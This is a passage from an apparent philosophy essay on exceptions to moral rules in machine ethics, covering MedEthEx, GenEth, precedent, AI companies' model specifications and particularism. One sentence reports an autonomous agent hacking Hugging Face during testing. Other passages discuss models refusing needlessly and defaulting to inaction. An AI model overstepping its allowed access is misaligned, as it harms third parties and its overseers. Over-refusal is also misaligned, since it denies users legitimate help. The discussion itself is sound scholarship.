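With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues report that the rule learned from four of them also covers the other 14. But those four don't settle what to do about Paul's first refusal. The most similar patient is the one with cancer, who would lose some quality of life as well as suffer harm. A rule that required both losses before the doctor tried again would fit the training cases equally well. MedEthEx extended the verdict to Paul because it is designed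 to favour rules that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this preference and say they would revise the rule if a new case went against it. Simplicity is not a moral reason to adopt a rule, although the ethicists' judgments happen to fit the simpler one here.

### GenEth and the swerving driver

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties and a fixed range of scores. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe GenEth, a later program that builds up both in a dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist judges them differently, GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then name a feature that only one of the cases has, or widen the range of scores to record a difference of degree. Pietroski similarly demanded that a further factor explain every exception.

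One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not interfere. From this, GenEth learns only that an action must not be much worse than its alternative for the driver's autonomy. In the next case, the driver wanders in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. GenEth then adds that a clear advantage in staying in lane is enough to justify an action, even at the expense of autonomy. A case about speeding to a hospital introduces two new features, the speed limit and imminent harm to people. After six cases the rule has five alternatives, among them:

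- the action is better for staying in lane;
- the action is better for preventing imminent harm.

Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid him. If the car took control, it would stay in the lane and hit the child. Taking control is better for staying in lane, so it is preferable under the rule's first alternative. Leaving the driver in control is better for preventing harm, so it is preferable under the second. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. GenEth guarantees consistency only for its training cases, and none of the six involves a conflict between staying in lane and a person's safety. Adding this situation as a seventh case would repair the rule, but somebody has to think of it first. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything one might expect of such a car.

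The researchers tested GenEth's rules by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or about 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases and one of the ethicists also worked on the project. That ethicist agreed with the program every time, and the other four agreed with it about 85 per cent of the time. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma for which the researchers had built MedEthEx.

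### A network without stated rules

MedEthEx produces a rule that a doctor can read and dispute, but the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a neural network that produces no such rule. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match the examples. Guarini's examples described one person killing another or allowing another to die, with various motives and consequences, and labelled each act acceptable or unacceptable. The trained network gave plausible answers about a variety of cases that were not among its training examples.

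This seems to favour moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles. Dancy had suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without them. Guarini questions this suggestion in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, which gives a central place to *surveyable* standards, those of limited length and complexity. A network may contain no sentence such as "killing for money is wrong" and still weigh that motive against an act. Guarini's later analysis of a network's internal states uses contributory standards of this kind to describe how the network groups cases. The lack of a written principle therefore doesn't show that the network's judgments follow none.

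Principles also matter when the network gets something wrong. Networks can be oversensitive to the particular cases in their training, and they can't offer an argument for their answers. Suppose a network accepted killing an attacker in self-defence but condemned letting the attacker die for the same reason. To decide which answer to change, people would compare the two cases, find the feature that differs and ask whether it should matter. Their answer would be at least a rough principle. Guarini concludes that a machine unable to question its initial cases would need a designer who had made no mistakes in choosing them.

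### Priorities from precedent

Courts have long learned exceptions from particular decisions. In Horty's account of precedent, a court that decides a case for a certain reason ranks that reason above the opposing reasons in the case. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as the rankings stay consistent. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposes that machines could acquire norms in the same way, one decision at a time.

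Imagine that a panel of Nora's neighbours rules on when she may break a promise, and that a machine records the rulings.

| Case | Reasons to keep the promise | Reason to stop and help | Ruling | New priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with Paul | promise | injury | Stop, because of the injury | injury above promise |
| Driving Paul to hospital | promise, operation | injury | Keep driving, because Paul would miss his operation | operation above injury |

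Nora is now driving another friend to an operation. The friend has also paid for the petrol, and an injured cyclist is sitting by the road. If the panel told Nora to stop because of the injury, it would rank the injury above every reason to drive on, including the operation. That would contradict the ruling about Paul's operation, so the panel must tell her to drive on. It can cite the operation as its reason, but not the promise alone, because that would rank a promise above an injury and contradict the ruling about the coffee.

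If the cyclist will also die without help, the panel could tell Nora to stop because of the injury and the danger to life together, or it could tell her to drive on. Either decision would be consistent with the earlier ruling, which placed the operation above an injury but did not rank it against an injury combined with mortal danger. The machine has no answer until the panel rules, and either ruling will add a priority. GenEth's learning method might have produced a guess, as MedEthEx did for Paul's infected cut. Precedent leaves the question open, which is safer if a person is available to decide but doesn't help if Nora is alone on the road with the machine.

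The machine's verdicts depend on which reasons it can record. If nobody has listed danger to life as a separate reason, it will treat the dying cyclist like one with a broken wrist and tell Nora to drive on. Requiring new decisions to be consistent with earlier ones also preserves early mistakes. If the neighbours had first ranked coffee with Paul above the stranger's injury, the machine would have required later decisions to follow that ranking until the neighbours overruled it.

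### Jumping the queue

A program could also learn from the judgments of the general public. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against cutting in line. Participants read short scenarios and judged whether it was acceptable for someone to cut. The scenarios varied the person's reason and the setting, such as a delicatessen or an airport. Someone who only needs a spoon, for example, has a better claim to go ahead than someone who wants to order lunch.

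The researchers related these judgments to the context and to assessments of how much the person cutting in line would gain, how much those waiting would lose, and what would happen if everybody in that position did the same. They then built a model of how people's preferences depend on such variables. This model predicted the participants' judgments more accurately than standard machine-learning methods.

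Asking what would happen if everybody did the same resembles Kant's test, but here the answer is one consideration among several, and a great enough need may outweigh it. The study is good evidence about when people tolerate an exception, but even a model that predicted every participant's judgment perfectly would not show whether they are right to tolerate it.

### The objection from intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim press this point against the Andersons, arguing that a rule learned from ethicists' verdicts is no better than the verdicts. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant features of a situation changed people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists do no better than other people, but admit in a footnote that the review they cite mainly examined whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs. *Taking Principles Seriously*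 (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) cites more direct studies, in which philosophers' judgments were as open to bias as anyone else's.

Kim and colleagues also object that "the doctor should accept the refusal" does not follow logically from "ethicists think the doctor should accept the refusal", which is a fact about ethicists. One could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, but that premise needs its own defence. Choosing whose judgments are fit for training also already requires some standard for judging well, which the program was supposed to provide.

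Hooker and Kim trace the problem to the scores. In one of the Andersons' examples, a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify an overseer. Hooker and Kim score notifying as (0, 1, −2) and staying silent as (0, −1, 2), so autonomy favours silence. But they deny that notifying violates the patient's autonomy. On their definition, an action violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what that person plans to do, and a report to the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. If the report led to a loss of privileges, the machine would need her informed consent in advance. The ethicists' intuition was therefore already in the scores before any learning began.

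In answer to the logical objection, the Andersons can say that their examples state that accepting *is* right, not that ethicists think it is, and a moral conclusion may follow from moral premises. Ross regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, comparable to observations in science. Observations can be wrong, and scientists correct them by comparing them with theories and other observations. Anderson and colleagues invoke the philosopher John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, which involves going back and forth between principles and cases and revising whichever seems less secure. An explicit rule like MedEthEx's suits this method because a critic can look for a patient who would be treated badly under it.

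Hooker and Kim themselves rely on intuitions about cases. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price for ten thousand investors. They argue that the Andersons' system could avoid endorsing this only by scoring the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough for a single investor. The example works as an objection because readers already think that framing the manager is wrong. The objection also assumes that the system adds up its scores, which MedEthEx does not do. Under Row A, a fully autonomous refusal stands however much harm or benefit is at stake, and a similar row could protect the manager however many people owned shares.

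Their definition of autonomy needs support as well. Many patients would feel that a machine that reports their refusals intrudes on them, even if it leaves all their plans intact. Hooker and Kim set this aside as a violation of autonomy only in the colloquial sense of going against someone's wishes. To show that their own sense is what matters morally, they would have to explain why it gives better results, and it is hard to see how they could do so without judging some cases.

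This reply defends the use of intuitions, but agreement among ethicists still doesn't prove that their verdicts are right. Experts who share a prejudice will agree with one another, and a program trained on their verdicts will learn the prejudice as a rule. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. An adviser like MedEthEx can hand such a case back to the doctor. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may face a situation where declining to choose is also a choice. A car that declines to decide while a child is in the road, for example, leaves the driver in control.

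## Language models given moral rules in ordinary language

People had to score each case for harm, benefit and autonomy before MedEthEx could learn from it, and someone had to enter the fact that the visitor was a murderer into the answer set programs. A large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce likely continuations of its input, needs neither step. Nora can write, "Don't lie for me, unless it protects someone from serious harm." The companies that build these models also write their rules in ordinary English and publish them as long documents.

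### Rules in words instead of code

Suppose Nora tells such a model that Karl is on the doorstep with a gun and wants to know where the postman is. She hasn't defined "serious harm" or stated that a man with a gun is dangerous. The model can still apply her exception because its training text contained many descriptions of armed men and what they do. It may also apply exceptions she left out. If she asks it to join a game of bluff, it will probably announce a queen when it holds a four, although the only exception she mentioned was for harm.

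With a language model, Nora loses the derivation. In the program for the visitor, the reduct showed exactly which rule had applied. A language model calculates each word from billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "rule against lying". It may add an explanation, such as "I kept quiet because he was armed", but it produces the explanation the same way it produces the answer, so the explanation doesn't prove that the rule played any part.

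This matters most in new cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those in training. Suppose the person asking carried a weapon in every training case where a lie was acceptable. The model might learn to lie when the person is armed, rather than when someone is in danger, and would then tell an unarmed poisoner where to find his victim. MedEthEx also had to choose between rules that fitted its cases equally well, but a doctor could read the rule it had chosen.

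A rule can reach a model through the conversation, as Nora's did, or through training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an earlier model on a short set of principles. An automated process rewarded outputs that fitted the principles and penalized the rest. After such training, a model may follow a principle that is not stated in the conversation, so the user has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

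### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the *Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition assigns every instruction to one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Source of the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages to the model | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages |
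| Developer | People who build applications on the model; some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | The person using the model; some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users and developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

To answer a request, the model should first collect every instruction that might be relevant. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or implied purpose of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. Text that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some.

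Horty's ordered defaults work similarly, but the Spec ranks instructions mainly by their source. Withhold beat Return in Nora's theory because a life matters more than a rifle, whereas a developer's instruction beats a user's in the Spec because of who wrote it, regardless of what either says. This settles many conflicts without moral weighing. It can't settle a conflict between two root rules, and there OpenAI wants the model to "default to inaction". Inaction is usually safe for a program that only answers questions, but it can be the worst choice for one that acts on someone's behalf, as it was with the borrowed inhaler.

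The lowest level is the closest to a default in Reiter's sense. One guideline is to avoid swearing, but a user can override it without mentioning swearing, by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI explains that these should not "quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a one-sided account has to ask for it, so the reason for the one-sided answer is clear from the request.

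OpenAI kept this distinction when it revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users may still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. In one of the new examples, a user who once described herself as a committed Democrat asks about a US Supreme Court decision. The model should give her the arguments of both the decision's supporters and its critics.

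OpenAI similarly recognises that the rule against lying can conflict with the rule to be warm. It has decided in advance that, by default, kindness doesn't outweigh honesty when a lie would work against the user, so the model should be polite but shouldn't flatter users with white lies that harm their interests.

OpenAI argues for writing such defaults down even if a capable model could work them out from general principles, because working them out afresh each time is impractical and makes the model less predictable. It also argues that intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, so people need a text that they can debate and change.

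The levels can change too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in September 2025 the company renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above "System", to make clear which rules nobody can override in a conversation. The same update introduced a principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the October 2026 edition moved this principle from root to user level, so users can now override it.

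### Anthropic's preference for judgment

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, an 84-page document for its Claude models. Most of it describes considerations for Claude to weigh when making "holistic judgments about what to do". Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom we trust to use judgment rather than follow "rigid checklists". Anthropic also wants Claude to find the best action in situations that a rule might not anticipate.

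The constitution therefore explains the reasons for its guidance at length. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the hope is that a model that understands reasons will generalize better than one trained to follow rules. Väyrynen's objection to bare lists of exceptions supports this hope, since a list without reasons gives little help with new kinds of case. But a model may learn to repeat an explanation without acting on it, so the hope has to be tested.

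Anthropic has a few rules, called hard constraints, that Claude should never break. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the constitution, gives the example that Claude should never give significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Anthropic grants that such rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it uses them for some behaviour where the stakes are especially high. It doesn't use them everywhere because Anthropic thinks rules can work badly in unforeseen situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

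The legal scholar Shany (2026) examines the constitution from the standpoint of human rights and asks what is lost when it does not name those rights explicitly, especially in relation to surveillance and armed conflict. Omitting a right is particularly risky in a document that relies on weighing considerations. If the document does not name the right to privacy, for example, the model may still consider privacy but has no set weight to give it.

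Thezvi contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the Spec's October 2026 edition may have widened the difference. Yet OpenAI also wants its models to use more judgment than before. It writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that they need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The new edition groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

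### Why some rules have no exceptions

OpenAI says its root rules mostly prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physically harm people, break the law or undermine the levels of authority. It wants such rules only where they are "necessary for the broad spectrum of developers and users". Like Anthropic's remark about predictability, this argument concerns the effects of having a strict rule, so both companies reason more like a legislature that forbids all drivers to drink than like Kant.

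A small calculation shows when that reasoning works. Suppose a request falls under a prohibition, and let q be the probability that it is a genuine exception. Refusing a genuine exception does an amount of damage r, and helping when there is no exception does an amount h. Helping has the lower expected cost if (1 − q)h < qr, which is the same as

q > h / (h + r).

If helping wrongly and refusing wrongly are equally bad, the model should help whenever an exception is more likely than not. If helping wrongly is 9,999 times as bad, the model should help only when the probability of an exception is above 99.99 per cent. The evidence rarely supports a probability that high because, as OpenAI points out, the model has access only to the current interaction and seldom has information about the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. A rule of "never" then gives almost the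 same results as careful weighing and is much easier to check.

The argument depends on r being small. Suppose a doctor is treating people infected in a biological attack and asks a model how the disease spreads. Patients could die if the model refuses to answer. A ban on discussing dangerous diseases would need an exception for her. Anthropic's constraint covers only help to an attack, so it needs no exception for treating the victims, much as Kant's maxim about self-love needed none for Curtius because it never covered him. Applying a rule without exceptions still requires judgment, because someone has to decide whether a particular answer would help an attack.

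### Karl's question under each document

Suppose Nora lets a model answer her messages while she is out and tells it to be helpful to the neighbours. The model has read in an earlier message that the postman is hiding in her kitchen. Karl, who has been threatening to shoot the postman, writes to ask where he is.

Under the October 2025 edition of the Spec, the model could reason as follows.

1. Karl's message reaches the model as the output of a tool, so it has no authority of its own. It matters only because Nora has asked the model to help the neighbours.
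2. Nora's instruction has user-level authority. Helping Karl would contribute to physical harm, which the root rules forbid, so her instruction doesn't apply to his question.
3. Nobody has lifted the default of truthfulness. The model should therefore decline to answer, without claiming that the postman has left town.

According to thezvi, OpenAI's explanation of the root rules in the October 2026 edition emphasizes physical harm less and exposing private information more. A man's hiding place is private information, so the result is probably the same.

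Suppose Nora reads Karl's message and writes back, "Tell him the postman has gone to the station." Nora is a user, and a user's explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness, so the model may tell this lie unless a higher rule forbids it. This exception depends on whether somebody with enough authority has asked for the lie, rather than on whether the hearer has a right to the truth, as Constant's did.

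A vague instruction doesn't permit the model to lie. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new edition in which a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes an exception only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

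Under Anthropic's constitution, the hard constraint on biological weapons doesn't apply to giving away the postman's hiding place. The model has to weigh a man's life against Karl's wish for an answer, which is easy, and it can again decline to answer without lying. The case is harder if silence would give the postman away. Anthropic wants Claude both to meet high standards of honesty and to reason with nuance about avoiding harm, so the result depends on how the model weighs the lie against the death, and a reader can't work it out by comparing levels of authority.

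If Karl instead asks for help spreading a deadly disease through the sorting office, OpenAI's root rules and Anthropic's hard constraint both forbid helping him, whatever reasons he gives.

### Too strict and too lenient

A model can apply a rule when an exception holds, or accept an exception that does not hold. It makes the first mistake if, for example, it needlessly refuses to answer the doctor because her question mentions a dangerous disease. A system that allows exceptions must also judge whether a claimed exception applies, or it may make the second mistake and tell Karl where the postman is because he says he only wants to apologise.

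In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model should check whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he confirms. Ordering it immediately would be too lenient, because a sudden wish for cake is what he wanted the model to guard against. If he asks for cupcakes for his child's class, the model should order them without checking. Questioning that order would be too strict, because although cupcakes are sweets, a planned treat for a class is hardly an impulse.

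Thezvi thinks that users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, so that an earlier instruction is at least considerably harder to override. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so the user can override his own instruction with a single confirmation. As with the cottage fence, it is hard to tell an exception from a violation. "Yes, order it anyway" could mean that the user has a good reason to suspend his rule, such as a birthday, or that he is breaking it.

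OpenAI can answer that a model that refused the cake would be deciding for the user which of his two wishes counted. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It also warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate. As a middle course, it proposes that the model raise what the user may have overlooked and then let him decide. For example, if he is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as his decision.

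OpenAI prefers strict limits when a model spends money. In an example that Clubic reports, a model booking a business trip to London first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a limit of twenty-four hours. It must then stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. The user may miss an excellent hotel that would have brought the total to $4,050, but can rely on the limit.

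OpenAI has also restricted the exception for actions that are only part of a test, which could otherwise excuse almost anything. The October 2026 edition contains a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the update followed OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Many tasks that look like tests are tests, so the rule will sometimes make a model more careful than it needs to be. By the calculation above, that is reasonable if the extra care does little harm and a mistake could damage somebody's computers.

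### Testing for both mistakes

A single score can hide which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary cases and 10 exceptions.

| Model | Ordinary cases right | Exceptions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies the rule | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 per cent |
| Makes exceptions too easily | 81 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 91 per cent |

The totals are nearly equal, although the first model misses every exception and the second makes nine false ones. A useful test reports the rates of missed and false exceptions separately. It also needs pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as Nora's visitor with and without his gun, because a model could otherwise succeed by responding to some incidental difference.

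Nora's walk to the café would make a good test of this kind. The model should change its advice when the stranger appears and again when the ambulance arrives, but not when the tester adds an irrelevant detail, such as that it is Tuesday. The tester should also reword each stage, since a model may respond correctly to "a stranger lies injured" but miss the same fact in "a man I don't know has hurt his leg and can't get up". A logic program doesn't have this problem once somebody has translated both sentences into the same symbol, but a language model has to do that translation itself.

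Researchers also have to choose what counts as a right answer. *When to Make Exceptions (2022)*, an early study, explored language models as accounts of human moral judgment, so the natural standard is agreement with people. A company that has published its rules can instead test whether its models follow them. These standards can conflict. For example, thezvi would give the man with the craving more protection than OpenAI does, so a model that agreed with thezvi would fail OpenAI's test.

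In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples. OpenAI compared successive models section by section and concluded that the improvement was real and broad, although a small part of it came from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI was assessing its own models, and compliance results for a whole section do not distinguish needless refusals from unjustified exceptions. Using few examples per rule also leaves little room for the closely matched cases needed to tell these two errors apart. OpenAI describes the scenarios as only one part of its testing, alongside more targeted assessments.

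Thezvi's main new criticism of the October 2026 edition is that many of its examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several reasons favour the same response. In one, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, instead of ignoring it or passing it on without permission. Thezvi finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and a person with that allergy would be unlikely to order it. Overdetermined examples are also weak tests, because a model that has learned the wrong rule can still get them right, as the model that responded to weapons instead of danger would if every dangerous visitor in the test carried a gun.

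OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models still did not fully reflect the Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. Among the reasons it had given in March were that training may lag behind the latest rules and that no training process can cover all the rare situations that come up when very large numbers of people use a model. Both reasons apply especially to exceptions. Many genuine exceptions are rare, so a model can follow a rule well in everyday use and still handle its exceptions badly.

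## What resists being written down or computed

When OpenAI conceded that no training process can cover every rare situation, it was referring to the methods of 2026. Some philosophers think that no method could capture all the exceptions to moral rules, because good judgment goes beyond any set of rules. Others who say that nobody can program morality may mean that everyday rules depend on endless unstated conditions, that words like "harm" have no sharp boundary, or that the reasoning would take too long. A machine might overcome one of these difficulties and still fail because of another.

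### Kindness and the missing premise

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody can write down what a good person knows. He uses the example of kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person's right matters more. A kind person must therefore also notice rights and recognise when they should prevail. McDowell concludes that the virtues are a single ability to see what a situation requires, rather than separate skills.

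Suppose Nora leaves a party to comfort her friend Paul, who is in trouble. We could present her reasoning as a deduction from two premises, that one ought to comfort friends in trouble and that Paul is in trouble. But both premises might also be true on an evening when she ought to stay, perhaps because the party is her sister's wedding and Paul has only lost at cards. The deduction doesn't explain why her concern for Paul should come first. A ranking of her concerns would explain it, but McDowell denies that anyone could draw one up in advance for every situation. On his view, Nora's whole idea of how to live makes Paul's trouble stand out as the fact to act on. Anyone who tried to write this idea down would have to give examples and add "and so on", relying on the reader to catch on.

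McDowell's direct evidence is that, however carefully someone writes a moral code, cases will "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seems wrong to her. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it. Most of his argument attacks the assumption that a person who judges consistently must be following a formula. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the correct series up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he wrote before 1000 ruled this out. Even a rule of arithmetic works only because people share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If moral judgment also depends on such a shared sense, that is no reason to dismiss it as arbitrary.

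This answers an objection to McDowell's view but does not establish the view, since people can state the rule "add 2". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if principles fall short in this way wherever people use concepts, ethics is not a special case. A Kantian would be content if the categorical imperative were no more limited than the basic rules of logic.

### Reasons that change sides

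Dancy bases his argument against codifying morality on holism, the view that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Leibowitz (2009), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, gives the example of an applicant who really wants the job. Her eagerness is a reason to hire her as a philosophy lecturer, but it may be a reason not to hire her as a guard at Abu Ghraib prison.

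Holism alone does not show that nobody can write the rules down. Richard Holton, in his half of the paper by Cullity and Holton, compares moral reasons with the care of a compost heap. Alkaline material helps the worms if the heap is too acidic and harms them if it is already too alkaline, but a gardener can state that principle in one sentence. Nora's default about the rifle was similar, since the loan supported returning the rifle only if nothing showed that Karl was violent. McKeever and Ridge therefore argue that holism is compatible with moral principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they think Kant was a holist about happiness. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law.

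Dancy needs the further premise that the relevant facts are endless, and he says there is no limit to the number of properties that can matter on occasion. McKeever and Ridge reply that a believer in principles can agree that even the colour of shoelaces may matter. The colour matters if Nora has promised to wear red ones, for example, but the principle about promises already covers that case. The particularist needs a case in which the colour is a reason apart from any promise or consequence, and such a case is hard to imagine.

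McKeever and Ridge also argue that moral knowledge requires principles. As Leibowitz reconstructs the argument, people sometimes know that an act is wrong. Since their powers of perception are limited, they can have registered only a limited number of relevant facts, which they could in principle list. From such a list McKeever and Ridge construct what they call a default principle. Strahovnik (2018), in *Defeasibility of Moral and Legal Norms*, sets out its conditions, which for lying would be as follows. An act is wrong because it is a lie if:

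- it is a lie;
- nothing else in the situation explains why its being a lie is not a reason against it;
- the reasons in favour of it, taken together, do not outweigh its being a lie.

Holism can't produce a counterexample to this principle, because the second condition excludes every case in which lying has no moral weight. Leibowitz objects that the principle may amount to little more than something particularists accept, that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. He compares it with the statement that an act is right if and only if it belongs to the set of all right acts. That statement has no exceptions, but it doesn't explain why any act is right.

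McKeever and Ridge answer that one can fill in the conditions. They think a wise person judges reliably in all sorts of new situations, and that this is possible only if a finite number of reasons and defeaters work in regular ways. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers doubt whether even wise people are that reliable. If a wise person's judgment can fail in completely unfamiliar situations, it need not rest on a complete set of principles.

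Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, argues that principles can't codify all or most of morality, but that at least two principles have no exceptions and that moral thinking depends partly on principles. A programmer could use such principles without believing that they cover all of morality.

### Principles that end with "that's it"

Holton combines particularism with a belief in principles. He thinks that no single finite set of principles yields every true moral verdict, but that every true verdict follows from some finite set of true principles and the facts. These claims are consistent because different verdicts can follow from different sets. He compares ethics with arithmetic. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic, but this doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary or prevent children from learning it.

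Deductive logic seems to rule this position out, because it is monotonic. If Nora's promise and a true principle implied that she ought to go to the café, that conclusion would still follow after she found the stranger. Holton therefore adds "that's it" to each principle and makes it a premise of each argument. "That's it" means that no other true principle and true facts *supersede* those in the argument. The superseding facts must include all the facts in the argument and at least one more, and together with their principle they must support an incompatible conclusion. Nora's walk then requires three principles.

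| Time | Principle |
|---|---|
| 4:30 | If you have promised to go, and that's it, you ought to go. |
| 4:40 | If you have promised to go, a stranger lies injured, and that's it, you ought to stay. |
| 4:50 | If you have promised to go, a stranger lies injured, an ambulance crew is treating him, and that's it, you ought to go. |

When Nora finds the stranger, she learns that the premise "that's it" in her first argument was false. She gives up that premise, so her reasoning is deductive throughout, whereas in default logic she kept all her premises and withdrew the conclusion.

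However, Nora still needs a reason to accept "that's it" at half past four. She can't have examined every fact and principle, and Holton agrees that nobody can be certain of this premise. She accepts it because she knows of nothing to the contrary, which is how a default works. Holton has made the inference deductive by moving the non-monotonic step into the choice of premises.

His account also requires a new principle at ten to five, because the principle about the stranger still supersedes the one about promises. In Horty's logic, the ambulance excluded the reason for staying, and the old default about promises applied again. A programmer following Holton would need a separate principle for each combination of facts that changes the verdict. Holton thinks the main use of his principles is to justify verdicts. He does not offer them as a method for discovering what to do, since one can't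 know in advance which set to start from.

The clause could also make false principles true. Consider "if you have promised to go, and that's it, you ought to stay away." To refute this, we need a case in which someone has promised and "that's it" is true. But a true principle with an irrelevant condition, "if you have promised to go, grass is green, and that's it, you ought to go", supersedes the false one in every such case. "That's it" is then never true for the false principle, so no case can refute it. Holton replies that a statement with an irrelevant condition is not a moral principle, but admits that the details aren't obvious. To apply his reply, we must already know that the colour of grass is irrelevant and the stranger's injury is not.

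In *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, Gomes (2007) argues that the "that's it" premise involves a vicious circle. Holton concedes that he explains "that's it" in terms of supersession and supersession partly in terms of "that's it", but he thinks we can understand the two together. Even if he is right, the premise only records that nothing else matters. Väyrynen's hedged principles give more guidance, because they direct Nora to ask what makes lies or broken promises objectionable.

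### The rowboat

Suppose philosophers agreed on every moral principle, and everyone accepted that Nora ought to keep her promise to row Paul across a lake if she can. A machine advising her would still have to work out whether she can.

McCarthy and Hayes met this difficulty when they tried to list the preconditions of actions. McCarthy called it the *qualification problem*, and in a 1980 paper he pointed out that crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions one lists, anybody can think of another. For example, the boat must not leak or be chained to the jetty, and the river must not be frozen.

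McCarthy put the assumption that things are normal into a formula. One version is

Boat(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → CanCross(x),

together with an instruction to assume as few abnormalities as the facts allow. McCarthy called this method *circumscription*. A default such as "if there is a boat, it can cross, as long as this is consistent with what you know" has much the same effect. The machine doesn't need to check for ice, leaks and chains before it reaches a conclusion.

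Now suppose Nora tells the machine that the boat has a hole the size of a fist. If no rule connects holes with sinking, "the boat has a hole" is consistent with "the boat can cross", and the machine still advises her to row. A programmer can add a rule that a boat with a hole is abnormal, but this rule needs its own exception, because a hole near the top of the side may do no harm on a calm day. Defaults save the programmer from listing everything that must be in order, but somebody still has to tell the machine what would count as a problem.

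Defaults help the machine recover from its mistakes. If the boat sinks and Nora reports this, a machine with a strict rule has contradictory information. A machine with a default withdraws its conclusion, but too late to keep Nora and Paul out of the water.

Nora also knows thousands of facts that don't matter, such as the price of coffee and the colour of her coat. A machine would waste most of its time if it tested every fact against every default, but it might miss the hole if it tested only a few. People usually notice the hole without going through the other facts, much as in McDowell's description, where Paul's trouble stood out for Nora at the party. A language model may also pick out the hole, but it isn't guaranteed to pick out every fact that matters.

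### Vehicles in the park

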